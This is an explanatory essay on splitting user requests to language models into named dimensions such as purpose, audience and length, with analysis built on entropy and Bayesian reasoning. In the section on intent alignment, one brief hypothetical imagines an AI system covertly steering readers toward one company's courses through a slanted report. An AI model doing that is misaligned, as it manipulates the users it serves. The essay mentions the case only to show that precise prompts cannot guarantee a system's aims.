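# Splitting user intent into explicit dimensions to align language-model outputs with the user's goal

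## User intent and the dimensions used to describe it

Splitting user intent into dimensions is a way of writing requests to large language models in which the user states separately what the output should be, what it is for, who will read it and so on. This leaves less for the model to infer. Practitioners have drawn up several checklists of these dimensions, but it is not clear why a filled-in checklist should work better than a plain request. The layout may help, or the benefit may come entirely from the extra information.

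Gang Peng, who works at Huizhou University in China and at the company behind one of these checklists, gives "analyse the online education market" as an example of an ambiguous prompt (the text a user sends to a model). Either a five-sentence overview or a 10,000-word investment analysis would answer it (Peng, 2026, *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*). A student might want a survey of research on the sector, with references. The manager of a tutoring company might want a table of competitors' prices in one country, and a textbook publisher considering the market might want a few pages ending in a yes or no. Each of these would be a competent answer to the prompt, but the student's survey wouldn't help the publisher decide whether to enter the market.

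*Intent* here means what the user wants from the output, whether stated or not. The publisher's wish for a recommendation is part of the intent even if nobody typed it. *Underspecification* means leaving out requirements that matter, so that several incompatible outputs fit the request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as cases where the prompt omits something essential and "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible".

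A prompt's length is a poor guide to how fully it conveys the user's intent. Yang and colleagues give the example of a detailed prompt for a travel-advice chatbot. It sets the task and a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't specify whether the chatbot should mention visa rules or bad weather. Peng considers the short prompt "give me a Tokyo itinerary" close to unambiguous, because nearly everyone who asks wants three to five days of popular sights with practical tips. And a user who has no preference about some feature of the output omits nothing essential by not mentioning it.

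A *dimension* is one named aspect of intent, such as purpose or audience, that can take different values. For the online education request, the audience might be investors, students or people who run courses. A *default* is the value a model assumes for a dimension the prompt does not state. A model given only the five words must still write at some length, for some audience and about some part of the world, so it uses defaults for all three. Often the default is what the user wanted, and the omission does no harm.

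### Three checklists

*Dimensional decomposition* means describing a request by giving a value for each of several named dimensions. A *prompt framework* is a fixed list of dimensions to fill in. Three such frameworks are relevant to the evidence.

5W3H has eight dimensions: what, why, who, when, where, how to do, how much and how it should feel. Peng traces the list to journalism and management. By 1913 American reporters were learning that the opening of a news story should answer who, what, when, where, why and how. Aristotle had listed much the same questions as the circumstances of a human action, and ancient teachers of rhetoric used them to work out what a dispute was about. 5W3H adds questions about quantity and tone because a request concerns a document that does not exist yet, whereas a journalist asks about an event that has already happened. Peng's implementation, the Prompt Protocol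 Specification (PPS), stores the eight values in a machine-readable file and then converts them into ordinary language for the model.

CO-STAR stands for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response. It comes from the data science division of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and GovTech's *Prompt Engineering Playbook* (2023) explains each field. RISEN stands for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing. Kyle Balmer devised it and explains it in the *Prompt Playbook*, part of Prompt Entrepreneur, a newsletter for people who use AI in business. GovTech tells readers to mix and match the CO-STAR fields, and Balmer compares RISEN to training wheels and says it is not the only or best framework.

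The table below fills in the running example under 5W3H for one imagined user, the textbook publisher. The last two columns give the CO-STAR and RISEN fields where each fact would most naturally go.

| 5W3H dimension | Value for the online education request | CO-STAR | RISEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Analyse the online education market and recommend whether to enter it | Objective | Instructions |
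| Why | The company must decide whether to launch a service | Context | End goal |
| Who | An industry analyst writing for the directors of a textbook publisher | Style, Audience | Role, Instructions |
| When | Figures from 2025 onwards | Context | Narrowing |
| Where | India | Context | Narrowing |
| How to do | Compare market segments, then the main competitors | No obvious field | Steps |
| How much | 1,500 words and one table | Response | Narrowing |
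| How it should feel | Plain and cautious | Style, Tone | Narrowing |

Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, matches the fields differently. Peng finds no place in CO-STAR for why, when, where or how much, and no place in RISEN for why, when, where or tone, and concludes that 5W3H contains both frameworks. This seems to conflict with how their makers describe them. In CO-STAR, GovTech's Response field covers length as well as format, and its example of Context is the reason for thanking a colleague, which is a "why". In RISEN, Balmer's End Goal field is explicitly for the prompt's purpose. Peng's own chart also marks context and response format as missing from 5W3H, so the claim that it contains the other two looks doubtful.

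The meanings of the letters in RISEN also vary. Peng expands the last two as "end goal" and "narrowing" in one place and as "expected output" and "nuances" in another, while Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Prompt Engineering*, a guide for librarians, uses "input" for the I and "expectation" for the E. An experiment that compares these frameworks therefore tests particular interpretations of them. Two frameworks with quite different headings may also collect almost the same facts.

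### Telling a system what you want, and having it try

Research on AI alignment also uses the word intent, but for what the AI is trying to do. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name *intent alignment*. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. Christiano's example is an assistant who buys apples for H in the belief that H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite the mistake, and learning more about H's tastes would make the assistant better but not more aligned.

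If a model gives a publisher the survey a student would need, because students seemed the likelier readers, it has made the same error as in the apples example. Naming the audience corrects this mistake. But if a system were trying to steer readers towards one company's courses, supplying all eight values would only give it better material for a slanted report. Decomposition helps give the system the right description of what the user wants, but even a perfect prompt can't ensure that the system tries to act on that description.

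Peng uses "intent alignment" in a title to mean how well the output serves the user's likely goal. This is easy to confuse with whether the system has the right aim. An output can serve the user's goal poorly because the system had the wrong aim, lacked information or was not good enough at the task. A better score after someone fills in a framework is therefore weak evidence about the system's motives.

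Splitting intent into dimensions fits more naturally in research on how people and AI systems interact. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides the problem into agreeing on what to produce (specification alignment), agreeing on how to produce it (process alignment) and helping the user check and understand the result (evaluation alignment). Its example of a poor specification, "Write me a TODO app", leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. Prompt frameworks mostly deal with specification, although 5W3H's "how to do" and RISEN's Steps also cover some of the process.

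A framework requires the user to specify their intent before the model has produced anything. Alternatively, the model can propose an interpretation for the user to correct or refine. In Terry and colleagues' example, the coding assistant replies that it understands the request as a web app for adding and deleting items. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes a travel agent program that, when asked for an "affordable and convenient" flight, proposes a price limit, a time window and a pair of airports. The user answers that a more distant airport is fine if it saves at least $100.

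This user quite possibly had no $100 rule until the proposal required one. Long and Chilton stress that people may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces. Christiano runs into the same difficulty, and considers "what H wants" an even more problematic notion than "trying". On this view, an aligned assistant also has to judge when to ask, given how much the choice matters to H, how sure the assistant already is and how annoying the question would be. So users don't always have a fully formed intent to write down, and filling in a list of fields might change their intent as well as record it.

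### What could explain a gain

Peng claims in the third paper that "structured intent encoding itself", rather than any particular framework, drives the improvement. Prompts written in 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN all scored about equally well on *goal alignment*, a rating from 1 to 5 of how well an output serves the user's likely intent, and all scored higher than a one-sentence request. Peng attributes this to decomposition reducing the number of ways a model can interpret the request, but warns that the scores were so close to the top of the scale that they could have hidden real differences between the frameworks.

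Even without that problem, a tie would show only that the choice of framework made little difference, not that structure itself mattered. Prompts in all three frameworks also contained information that the one-sentence request lacked, and Peng had conceded in the first paper that this richer content might explain part of the advantage. The advantage could have at least three causes.

An **information effect** is a gain that comes from facts the structured prompt contains and the plain one lacks. If it were the only cause, the layout would not matter. The publisher could write:

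> Write as an industry analyst for the directors of a textbook publisher, who must decide whether to launch a service in India's online education market. Analyse the market and recommend whether they should launch. Use figures from 2025 onwards. Compare the market segments and then the main competitors. Write 1,500 words, include one table, and keep the tone plain and cautious.

This should work exactly as well as listing the same facts under eight headings. The gain should be largest where the model's defaults would have been wrong, and disappear where they would have been right. Frameworks should perform equally well when they include the same facts, and differently when one omits a fact that matters.

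A **form effect** is a gain that comes from labelling and separating the same facts. If this were the only effect, the eight headings should beat the paragraph above even though the publisher learns and states nothing new, and adding headings should improve even a request that was already complete. Testing for a form effect requires a *content-matched control*, a comparison prompt with the same facts in a different form. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) partly does this by giving models the same eight fields as JSON, a data format meant for software, and as text under headings. It does not compare either format with an ordinary paragraph.

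An **elicitation effect** is a gain that comes from empty fields making users work out and state what they want. It happens before the model reads anything. If it were the only effect, the publisher could fill in the fields, remove the headings, send the text as a paragraph and keep the whole benefit. Users who had already thought everything through would gain nothing. *Automatic expansion*, in which a model fills in the dimensions from the user's short request, would also bring no gain unless the user then read the draft and reconsidered.

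Peng's 50-person user study provides some sign of elicitation. One participant, who had to design a survey about flood response, reported not knowing where to start until the framework helped to settle the purpose, target population and timing. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show whether ten minutes of planning on a blank sheet of paper would have helped as much.

The information and elicitation effects are easy to confuse because whatever a user works out reaches the model as information, so the prompt alone isn't enough to distinguish them. To separate them, a researcher would have to give some people the fields and others an empty box with an instruction to include as much detail as possible, then compare what they write. If both groups state the same facts, the fields elicited nothing extra.

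Read strictly, Peng's claim about structure requires a form effect. A looser reading could include elicitation, since the structure of the blank form gets people thinking. If information is the sole cause, the claim is wrong, and the sensible advice to users is to say more, in whatever layout they like. If there is a form effect, software makers could improve people's prompts by rearranging them, without asking users anything. If the benefit comes from elicitation, a tool that fills in the fields for the user removes the step that helped.

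## How stating a dimension narrows the possible interpretations

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) formalizes Peng's idea that decomposing a request narrows its possible interpretations. Its definitions were written for questions that a model asks its user, but they also apply to frameworks, because filling in a field answers a question such as "Who is this for?"

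### Requests as sets of outputs

Let H be the set of all outputs that meet the stated requirements, and H* the set of outputs the user would accept. If the user asks only for an analysis of the online education market, H contains the student's survey, the tutoring manager's price table, the publisher's recommendation and many other documents. The publisher's H* contains only the recommendation, which could be worded in various ways. Kobalczyk and colleagues call a request ambiguous when H contains all of H* and other outputs.

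Each added requirement removes the outputs that fail it and never adds any. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) uses this relation to define a prompt's specificity as its number of constraints. But the count is only a rough guide to how much the set of acceptable outputs shrinks. "Write for adults" removes almost nothing from a set of market analyses, while "end with a yes or no" removes most of them.

Kobalczyk and colleagues divide a request into requirements, which an output either meets or fails, and context, which only affects how much the user prefers one passing output to another. The distinction isn't always obvious. "1,500 words and one table" is a requirement. "The company must decide whether to launch a service" is closer to context, since no output strictly fails it, though it makes a survey without a conclusion a poor choice. Their results concern only requirements, so they apply to purpose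 or audience only to the extent that stating the purpose or audience rules out some outputs.

Users don't necessarily have to fill in every field. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) studies the same problem in arithmetic and logic, looking for the smallest set of missing values that settles the answer. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the only missing value needed to work out how many she has now is the starting number. For a report, the equivalent would be the shortest list of dimensions that shrinks H to H*. If the audience and purpose already dictate a short memo, a format field adds nothing. But the egg problem is visibly unsolvable without the starting number, whereas a model can always write some report, so the user may not notice that a value was missing.

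### Measuring how much a statement narrows

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. To apply it here, group the outputs in H into interpretations, meaning kinds of output that the user would regard as the same answer, and give each interpretation i a probability p(i). Then:

> entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Entropy is measured in bits. For N equally likely interpretations, it is log₂ N, the number of times you would have to halve N to reach one. Two interpretations give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. If one interpretation is certain, the entropy is zero.

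The information gain from an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so Kobalczyk and colleagues rank questions by *expected* information gain, the average over the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a quarter of the interpretations are for students, and the question asked is whether the report is for students. A yes leaves a quarter of the interpretations and gains 2 bits. A no leaves three quarters and gains about 0.42 bits. The expected gain is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. A yes-or-no question that split the interpretations evenly would gain 1 bit either way, the highest average such a question can reach.

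There is a quicker way to calculate the expected gain. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) note in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that it also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if you knew the right interpretation. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that each interpretation fixes a single true answer, so the subtracted part is zero. An even split into n pieces therefore gains log n, however large H was to begin with.

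The maximum gain is log|H| − log(|H|/n) = log n, where |H| is the number of members of H and n is the number of pieces. Kobalczyk and colleagues instead print a maximum gain proportional to log(|H|/n), which is the entropy that remains inside one piece. The slip doesn't affect their method, because their algorithm scores a question by the entropy of its answers. They correctly conclude that questions with more possible answers can gain more, but this follows from log n, not from the printed expression, which falls as n rises.

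### Sixty-four interpretations

Suppose the request about online education has four possible audiences, and each audience has two possible purposes:

| Audience | Possible purposes |
|---|---|
| Students | Learn how the sector works, or compare prices |
| Managers of a tutoring company | Compare prices, or decide whether to launch a service |
| Directors of a textbook publisher | Decide whether to launch a service, or decide whether to buy a company |
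| Investors | Decide whether to buy a company, or learn how the sector works |

The output could be a memo or a set of slides, and there are four variants for everything else, such as which part of the market to concentrate on. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 interpretations. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits. The publisher now states three dimensions in turn:

| Latest statement | Interpretations left | Entropy left | Gain | Chance that a random pick is the intended one |
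|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6 bits | | 1/64 |
| Audience: directors of a textbook publisher | 16 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1/16 |
| Purpose: decide whether to launch a service | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/8 |
| Format: memo | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1/4 |

Three short statements raise the chance of hitting the intended interpretation from under 2% to 25%.

There are four purposes in all, but stating the purpose gains only 1 bit, because the audience had already ruled out two of them. If the publisher had stated the purpose first, it would have cut 64 interpretations to 16 and gained 2 bits, and the audience would then have gained only 1. The chain rule for entropy covers both orders:

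> gain from audience and purpose together = gain from audience + gain from purpose once the audience is known

The total gain is 3 bits, whichever dimension is stated first. Adding the two separate gains would give 4 bits because it counts the overlap twice. A framework with eight dimensions can therefore narrow the interpretations much less than eight independent facts would. CO-STAR's Style and Tone fields probably overlap in this way.

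Overlap also complicates *ablation*, where an experimenter removes one part of a prompt and measures what changes. Removing the purpose from the publisher's full prompt would lose 1 bit, although stating the purpose alone provides 2 bits. A dimension can look unimportant because the others already imply most of it.

The equal probabilities keep the arithmetic simple, but real models choose some options more often than others. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) gave DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4.1 prompts such as "Pick a book of the Bible", and their choices were more concentrated than in an even draw. Suppose a model gives students a 70% probability and each other audience 10%. Naming the audience then provides an average of about 1.4 bits of information instead of 2. It raises the probability of the right audience from 70% to 100% for a student and from 10% to 100% for the publisher, and we should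 expect this difference if naming the audience helps by supplying information.

Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all candidates as equally likely, because those a model rates most likely may not be the ones the user has in mind. In their animal-guessing game, questions chosen using the model's probabilities did worse than questions chosen using equal probabilities.

### No credit for headings

These calculations don't depend on layout. One framework might have separate fields for who and why, and another a single context field that holds both facts. The publisher's values leave the same eight interpretations in either framework, or when stated in a sentence in the middle of a paragraph. The account therefore predicts that only the information matters, which explains the independence from the framework in Peng but not an effect of form.

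Peng's third paper also uses entropy as an analogy to describe the results, without measuring any of the quantities. It proposes that structured prompts lower the entropy of the user's intent given the prompt, which in turn lowers the entropy of the intent given the output, "through the data processing inequality". But the inequality does not guarantee the second step. If the output depends on the user's intent only through the prompt, the inequality means that the output can contain no more information about that intent than the prompt does. A more informative prompt raises this limit, but the model might still ignore the extra information.

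The inequality implies that structure alone can't add information about what the user wants. A program that rearranges a paragraph under headings has only that paragraph to work from, and automatic expansion has only the user's one sentence. Both could still help the model that writes the output make better use of what the user did say. For example, headings might stop it from overlooking the fourth requirement in a long paragraph. If there is a form effect, it has to come from such imperfect reading, which the account of H and H* leaves out.

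### Narrowing to the wrong place

Suppose an expansion tool wrongly fills in the publisher's audience as "investors". The 64 interpretations fall to 16 and the entropy falls by 2 bits, just as they would with the correct value. But the intended interpretation is no longer among the 16, so the chance of picking it drops from 1/64 to zero, and adding correct values later can't restore it. If the publisher then adds that the purpose is to decide whether to launch a service, no interpretation in the example fits both values, and the model has to disregard one.

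Guessing a value can still help, but only if the tool guesses better than the model that writes the output would have. If the tool guesses the audience correctly with probability q, the chance of matching the intended interpretation becomes q/16. This is higher than 1/64 only if q is above 1/4, the model's chance of picking the right audience at random.

Kobalczyk and colleagues exclude wrong values by assuming that the user answers truthfully. They acknowledge in a footnote that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but leave out this noise for simplicity. Under their definition, a request is ambiguous only if H contains all of H*. After a wrong value, H no longer contains all of H*, so a request can count as unambiguous and still have no chance of getting the user what they want.

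Low entropy in a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence that it has understood the user. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses prompts such as "Think of a food" and describes how a model can settle on haggis or pizza before it produces its first word. Its answers then vary little, even though the user has not indicated which food they want.

Outputs can also vary while the interpretation stays fixed. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates the two kinds of variation for models that choose a plan, which it calls an intent, before writing a response:

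> entropy of responses = entropy of plans + entropy of responses given the plan − entropy of plans given the response

The last term corrects for plans that a reader could not recover from the response. The model produces this plan, so it may not be what the user had in mind.

In the first paper, Peng hypothesizes that filling in only three to five dimensions "substantially reduces output variance". Variance could fall because the model now writes what the user wanted, because it words the same plan more uniformly, or because it writes the same wrong report every time. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the outputs with what the user wanted as well as with each other.

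### Prompting as Bayesian inference

So far a stated requirement has simply deleted interpretations. In a Bayesian account it makes some more probable and others less:

> P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

P(task) is the *prior*, the probability of each task before the model reads the prompt. A mention of company directors is common in requests for market-entry memos and rare in requests for student surveys, so it favours the memo. The survey can still be more probable overall if its prior is high enough.

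*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt by inferring the hidden pattern, or *concept*, they share. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies in the training text often move from a name to a nationality, and the model infers that the prompt follows the same pattern. It then predicts the next word by averaging over the possible concepts, weighted by their probabilities.

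Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, such a model makes the best possible prediction, but only under strong assumptions. The model must fit its training distribution exactly, and that distribution must include the right concept. The examples must also favour this concept strongly enough to outweigh the errors caused by the difference between prompts and ordinary text. In their experiments on small models trained on artificial text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on concepts absent from their training data. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%.

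Under this theory, the format of a request could affect the output even when the facts stay the same, because Xie and colleagues count formatting, such as the marks that separate examples, among the things that can make a prompt unlike the training text. Headings might help by making a request resemble the briefs a model saw in training, or hurt by making it look less familiar. This stretches a theory about worked examples to cover written instructions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some support for doing so, since it treats the outputs of large models as inference about hidden concepts from the context in general.

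The Bayesian account applies only if real models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Small models can do so on artificial tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, performed exact Bayesian inference on tasks where the correct probabilities were known. One task was to eliminate hypotheses, as a requirement eliminates them from H. A follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), found similar internal geometry in production models but did not claim that they compute true Bayesian probabilities for natural language. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes two ways transformers infer a task, only one of which is approximate Bayesian inference, used to retrieve tasks memorised in training.

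There is also evidence against the view that in-context learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner's predictions would stay the same on average after it generated extra data points itself. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 continue a series of data points. In some settings, the models' predictions drifted after they had generated extra points, as if they had learned from their own guesses.

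Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues gave models the results of up to six experiments on an invented protein and asked how probable each of eight protein classes was. Without reasoning, all five models departed from Bayes' rule and ended up giving the right class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it got close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task.

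However, Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior and the probability of each experimental result, while a request for a market analysis comes with neither. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems coordinating AI agents should follow Bayes' rule, notes that the correct Bayesian answer is often unclear for pretrained models. If a model started with a poor idea of who sends such requests, it could do the arithmetic perfectly and still give the publisher a student's survey.

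### What users leave unsaid

In conversation, people also draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said but didn't. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. In its example, the speaker may use only one word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square.

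A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. A speaker who means the blue circle would do better to say "circle", which leaves no doubt. The model has this speaker say "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally useful, so the speaker says each half the time. A *pragmatic* listener works backwards from these choices:

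> P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(speaker chooses those words | meaning)

If both blue objects were equally likely beforehand, "blue" gets a weight of 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle, which makes the square 60% likely and the circle 40%. The listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". As in the Bayesian account, a strong prior can override this, and the circle would remain the better guess if it were more than one and a half times as likely as the square beforehand.

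The full model also includes the effort of speaking, which affects what an omission from a prompt implies. A publisher who specifies the country, length and tone but not the format probably doesn't mind about the format. Leaving out the format is much weaker evidence of this in a five-word prompt, because the publisher has left out nearly everything to save effort.

A user who leaves a form's country field blank is less likely to have forgotten about location than one who leaves it out of an unlabelled prompt, so the blank suggests that any country will do. Labelled fields could therefore help even when both versions state the same facts, provided that the tool shows the blanks to the model instead of deleting them. The account of H and H* doesn't cover this effect because it counts only stated requirements.

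All this depends on users choosing their words with the model's interpretation in mind. People who haven't yet worked out what they want, like Long and Chilton's traveller, probably don't do this, so the model can't infer anything from what they leave out.

The model must also treat what the user leaves out as a choice, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested models on a game in which a listener hears a clue such as "early winter" and guesses the intended point on a scale from hot to cold. The largest models were nearly as accurate as people. Adding an explicit rational-speech-act calculation helped models produce clues but did not significantly improve their guesses.

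Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested whether language models' predictions reflect the expectation that a speaker will say something worth saying. After reading that Mary is a surprising person, people tend to find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel. The models still assigned a higher probability to "shovel". Reasoning models showed the human pattern when asked for a judgment, but only if the text contained an explicit cue such as the word "surprising". When the cue lay in the grammar or in the fact that two people were talking, the results were inconsistent. Leaving the format out of a prompt is at least as subtle a cue, so a user who cares about the format would do better to state it.

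## What a model assumes when a dimension is left out

Short prompts often work because the model's defaults match what the user wanted. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions, some of which omitted details. When the speaker relied on the listener to fill the gaps by ordinary conversational inference, GPT, Claude and Gemini models did so in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. A request for a market analysis leaves far more open than a building instruction, and people differ more in what they want from it.

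### How often the defaults are right

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They drew up 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some came from existing prompts. GPT-4o generated others, either by predicting what could go wrong or by finding faults in smaller models' outputs. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and omitted the rest.

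The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. The rate varied a lot with the type of requirement:

| Requirements | Share guessed |
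|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applying to every output | 53.2% |
| Applying only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From imagining what could go wrong | 40.0% |
| From faults in smaller models' outputs | 21.5% |

One example of a conditional requirement is to warn travellers about weather that might disrupt an activity. The low rate for such requirements is, if anything, too high, because the LLM judges were told to pass an output whenever the condition didn't arise. The high rate for existing prompts suggests that developers use many of their words to ask for what the model would do anyway.

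The overall figure of 41.1% depends heavily on which requirements are on the list. One requirement, that product descriptions be in English, is easy to guess when the prompt is in English. Others were included because small models had failed to meet them. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed only 25.1% of the requirements. Yang and colleagues also looked for requirements that many developers would share and dropped overly specific ones, so their results are weak evidence about wishes peculiar to one user, such as the publisher's interest in India.

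Defaults are also less stable than responses to stated requirements. When a requirement was unstated, the rate at which outputs met it varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, the rate at which outputs met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmable text between its May and August 2024 versions. This matters most to developers who reuse a prompt thousands of times, since they are unlikely to test for a requirement they never thought to write down.

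Updates to newer models can still cause errors on items the previous version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models grade how relevant documents were to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but wrongly graded 5.7% of the items that the older model had graded correctly. But the prompt stated this task, so the result doesn't show whether updates are still more likely to break unstated requirements than stated ones.

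### What newer models do with a gap

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Such agents run many searches and write long reports with citations. The researchers took detailed research questions and removed the scope (such as the period, place or population), replaced technical terms with vague ones, or removed preferences about the answer. They then scored each report against the original question.

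Removing the scope or the technical terms significantly lowered the scores for most agents and question sets. Removing the preferences usually had less effect, though one of the three sets had only 27 questions with a preference to remove, so a modest effect there would have been hard to detect. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so the publisher could receive an accurate, well-sourced report on the wrong country.

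The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. More of their search terms came from neither the user's question nor anything they had found. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the models relied more on what they had learned in training.

Running the prompt again doesn't reliably reveal a missing detail. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) removed details from short programming problems and had models write ten programs for each. All ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the problems, depending on the model and the test set. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that users rarely know what the model lacks, so they can't easily spot the missing detail themselves either.

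### Intent Signal Theory

Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, proposes a way to calculate how much of the user's intent a prompt omits. Each dimension i has a weight w_i for its importance to the task, and the weights add up to 1. The mask m_i is 1 if the prompt states the dimension and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

> encoding loss = 1 − Σ w_i m_i

Suppose the publisher types only "analyse the online education market", and the model writes a 1,500-word overview of the world market for general readers. With five dimensions and some invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

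| What the publisher wants | Weight | Stated in the prompt | Output has some value | Output has the right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: analyse the online education market | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Purpose: decide whether to launch a service | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Audience: directors of a textbook publisher | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Country: India | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Length: 1,500 words | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
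| **Weighted total** | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The encoding loss is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Stating the audience and country as well would reduce it to 0.35.

The last two columns are Peng's scores for the output, which also range from 0 to 1. *Structural recovery* measures whether the output has something in each slot, and *fidelity recovery* measures whether it has what the user wanted. Peng defines *intent drift* as 1 minus the weighted fidelity. The drift here is 0.60, which is smaller than the encoding loss because the default length happened to be right. The report looks complete, with a perfect structural score, but it misses most of what the publisher wanted.

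The weights are harder to obtain than the example suggests. Peng proposes estimating them by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much fidelity falls. But if the model guesses the missing value correctly, fidelity doesn't fall, and the dimension gets a low weight even if the user cares about it a lot. The mask has the same weakness as entropy, because a wrong value lowers the encoding loss as much as the right one.

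The formula, like the entropy calculations, does not account for layout. Peng writes that what varies between prompt styles is "not primarily linguistic surface but encoding completeness". That describes an effect of the information in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Peng's framework comparison that structured encoding itself produces the gain.

### Public and private values

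Peng calls a value *public* if the model's training makes it predictable enough to fill in suitably, and *private* if it is specific to the user and departs from the usual defaults. In the example, the length is public and India is private. The same dimension can be public in one request and private in another, because the classification depends on the task, the model and the rest of the prompt. In Peng's experiments, 31.5% of the cases were classified as public.

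The division helps explain why models in Yang and colleagues' study guessed format so well, since many people want a summary at the top. It explains the conditional requirements less well. A warning about the monsoon is useful to nearly every traveller it affects, so wanting one isn't private, but the models often left such warnings out. The requirement would still be classified as private in an experiment that removed it and checked whether fidelity fell. But the model would have failed to apply common knowledge, and a better model could include the warning without learning anything about the user.

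### The theorem of irreversible intent loss

Peng's theorem concerns a single omitted value, v, such as the publisher's choice of India. It has three assumptions:

- **A1.** The model has only the prompt, P, and what it learned in training, M. It has no memory of the user, retrieved documents or earlier turns.
- **A2.** The prompt does not state v.
- **A3.** P and M provide almost no information about v at the level of detail required, or I(v; P, M) ≈ 0.

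The *mutual information* I(v; P, M) is the expected reduction in uncertainty about v from learning P and M. If the publisher is equally likely to have meant any of eight countries, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about v. If nothing in the prompt hints at the country, all 3 bits remain and the mutual information is zero.

Under A1, the user's choice can affect the output only through what the model has to work with:

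> v → (P, M) → output

The data processing inequality then gives:

> I(v; output) ≤ I(v; P, M)

Under A3, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the left-hand side must be too. Peng concludes that no model can do better than substitute something generic for v. With eight equally likely countries, even a perfect model would pick the right one only an eighth of the time.

The argument is valid, but A3 already states that the value can't be recovered from the prompt and the model's training. The inequality adds only that no processing can make up for this. It doesn't show that any particular value is lost. If the publisher's prompt mentioned a budget in rupees, A2 would still hold because the prompt wouldn't name the country. But A3 would fail, and the model could make a good guess that the country is India.

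A3 also doesn't distinguish private values from public ones. A trained model is the same for every user, so M can't contain information about which value a new user has in mind. It can only help the model judge which values are common and which are likely given the prompt. Suppose 99% of people who ask for a Tokyo itinerary want the popular sights. The uncertainty about what a user wants is then only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information can't exceed 0.08 bits and A3 holds, even though the default is right 99% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out doing better than a generic default, but it means the "loss" can be harmless.

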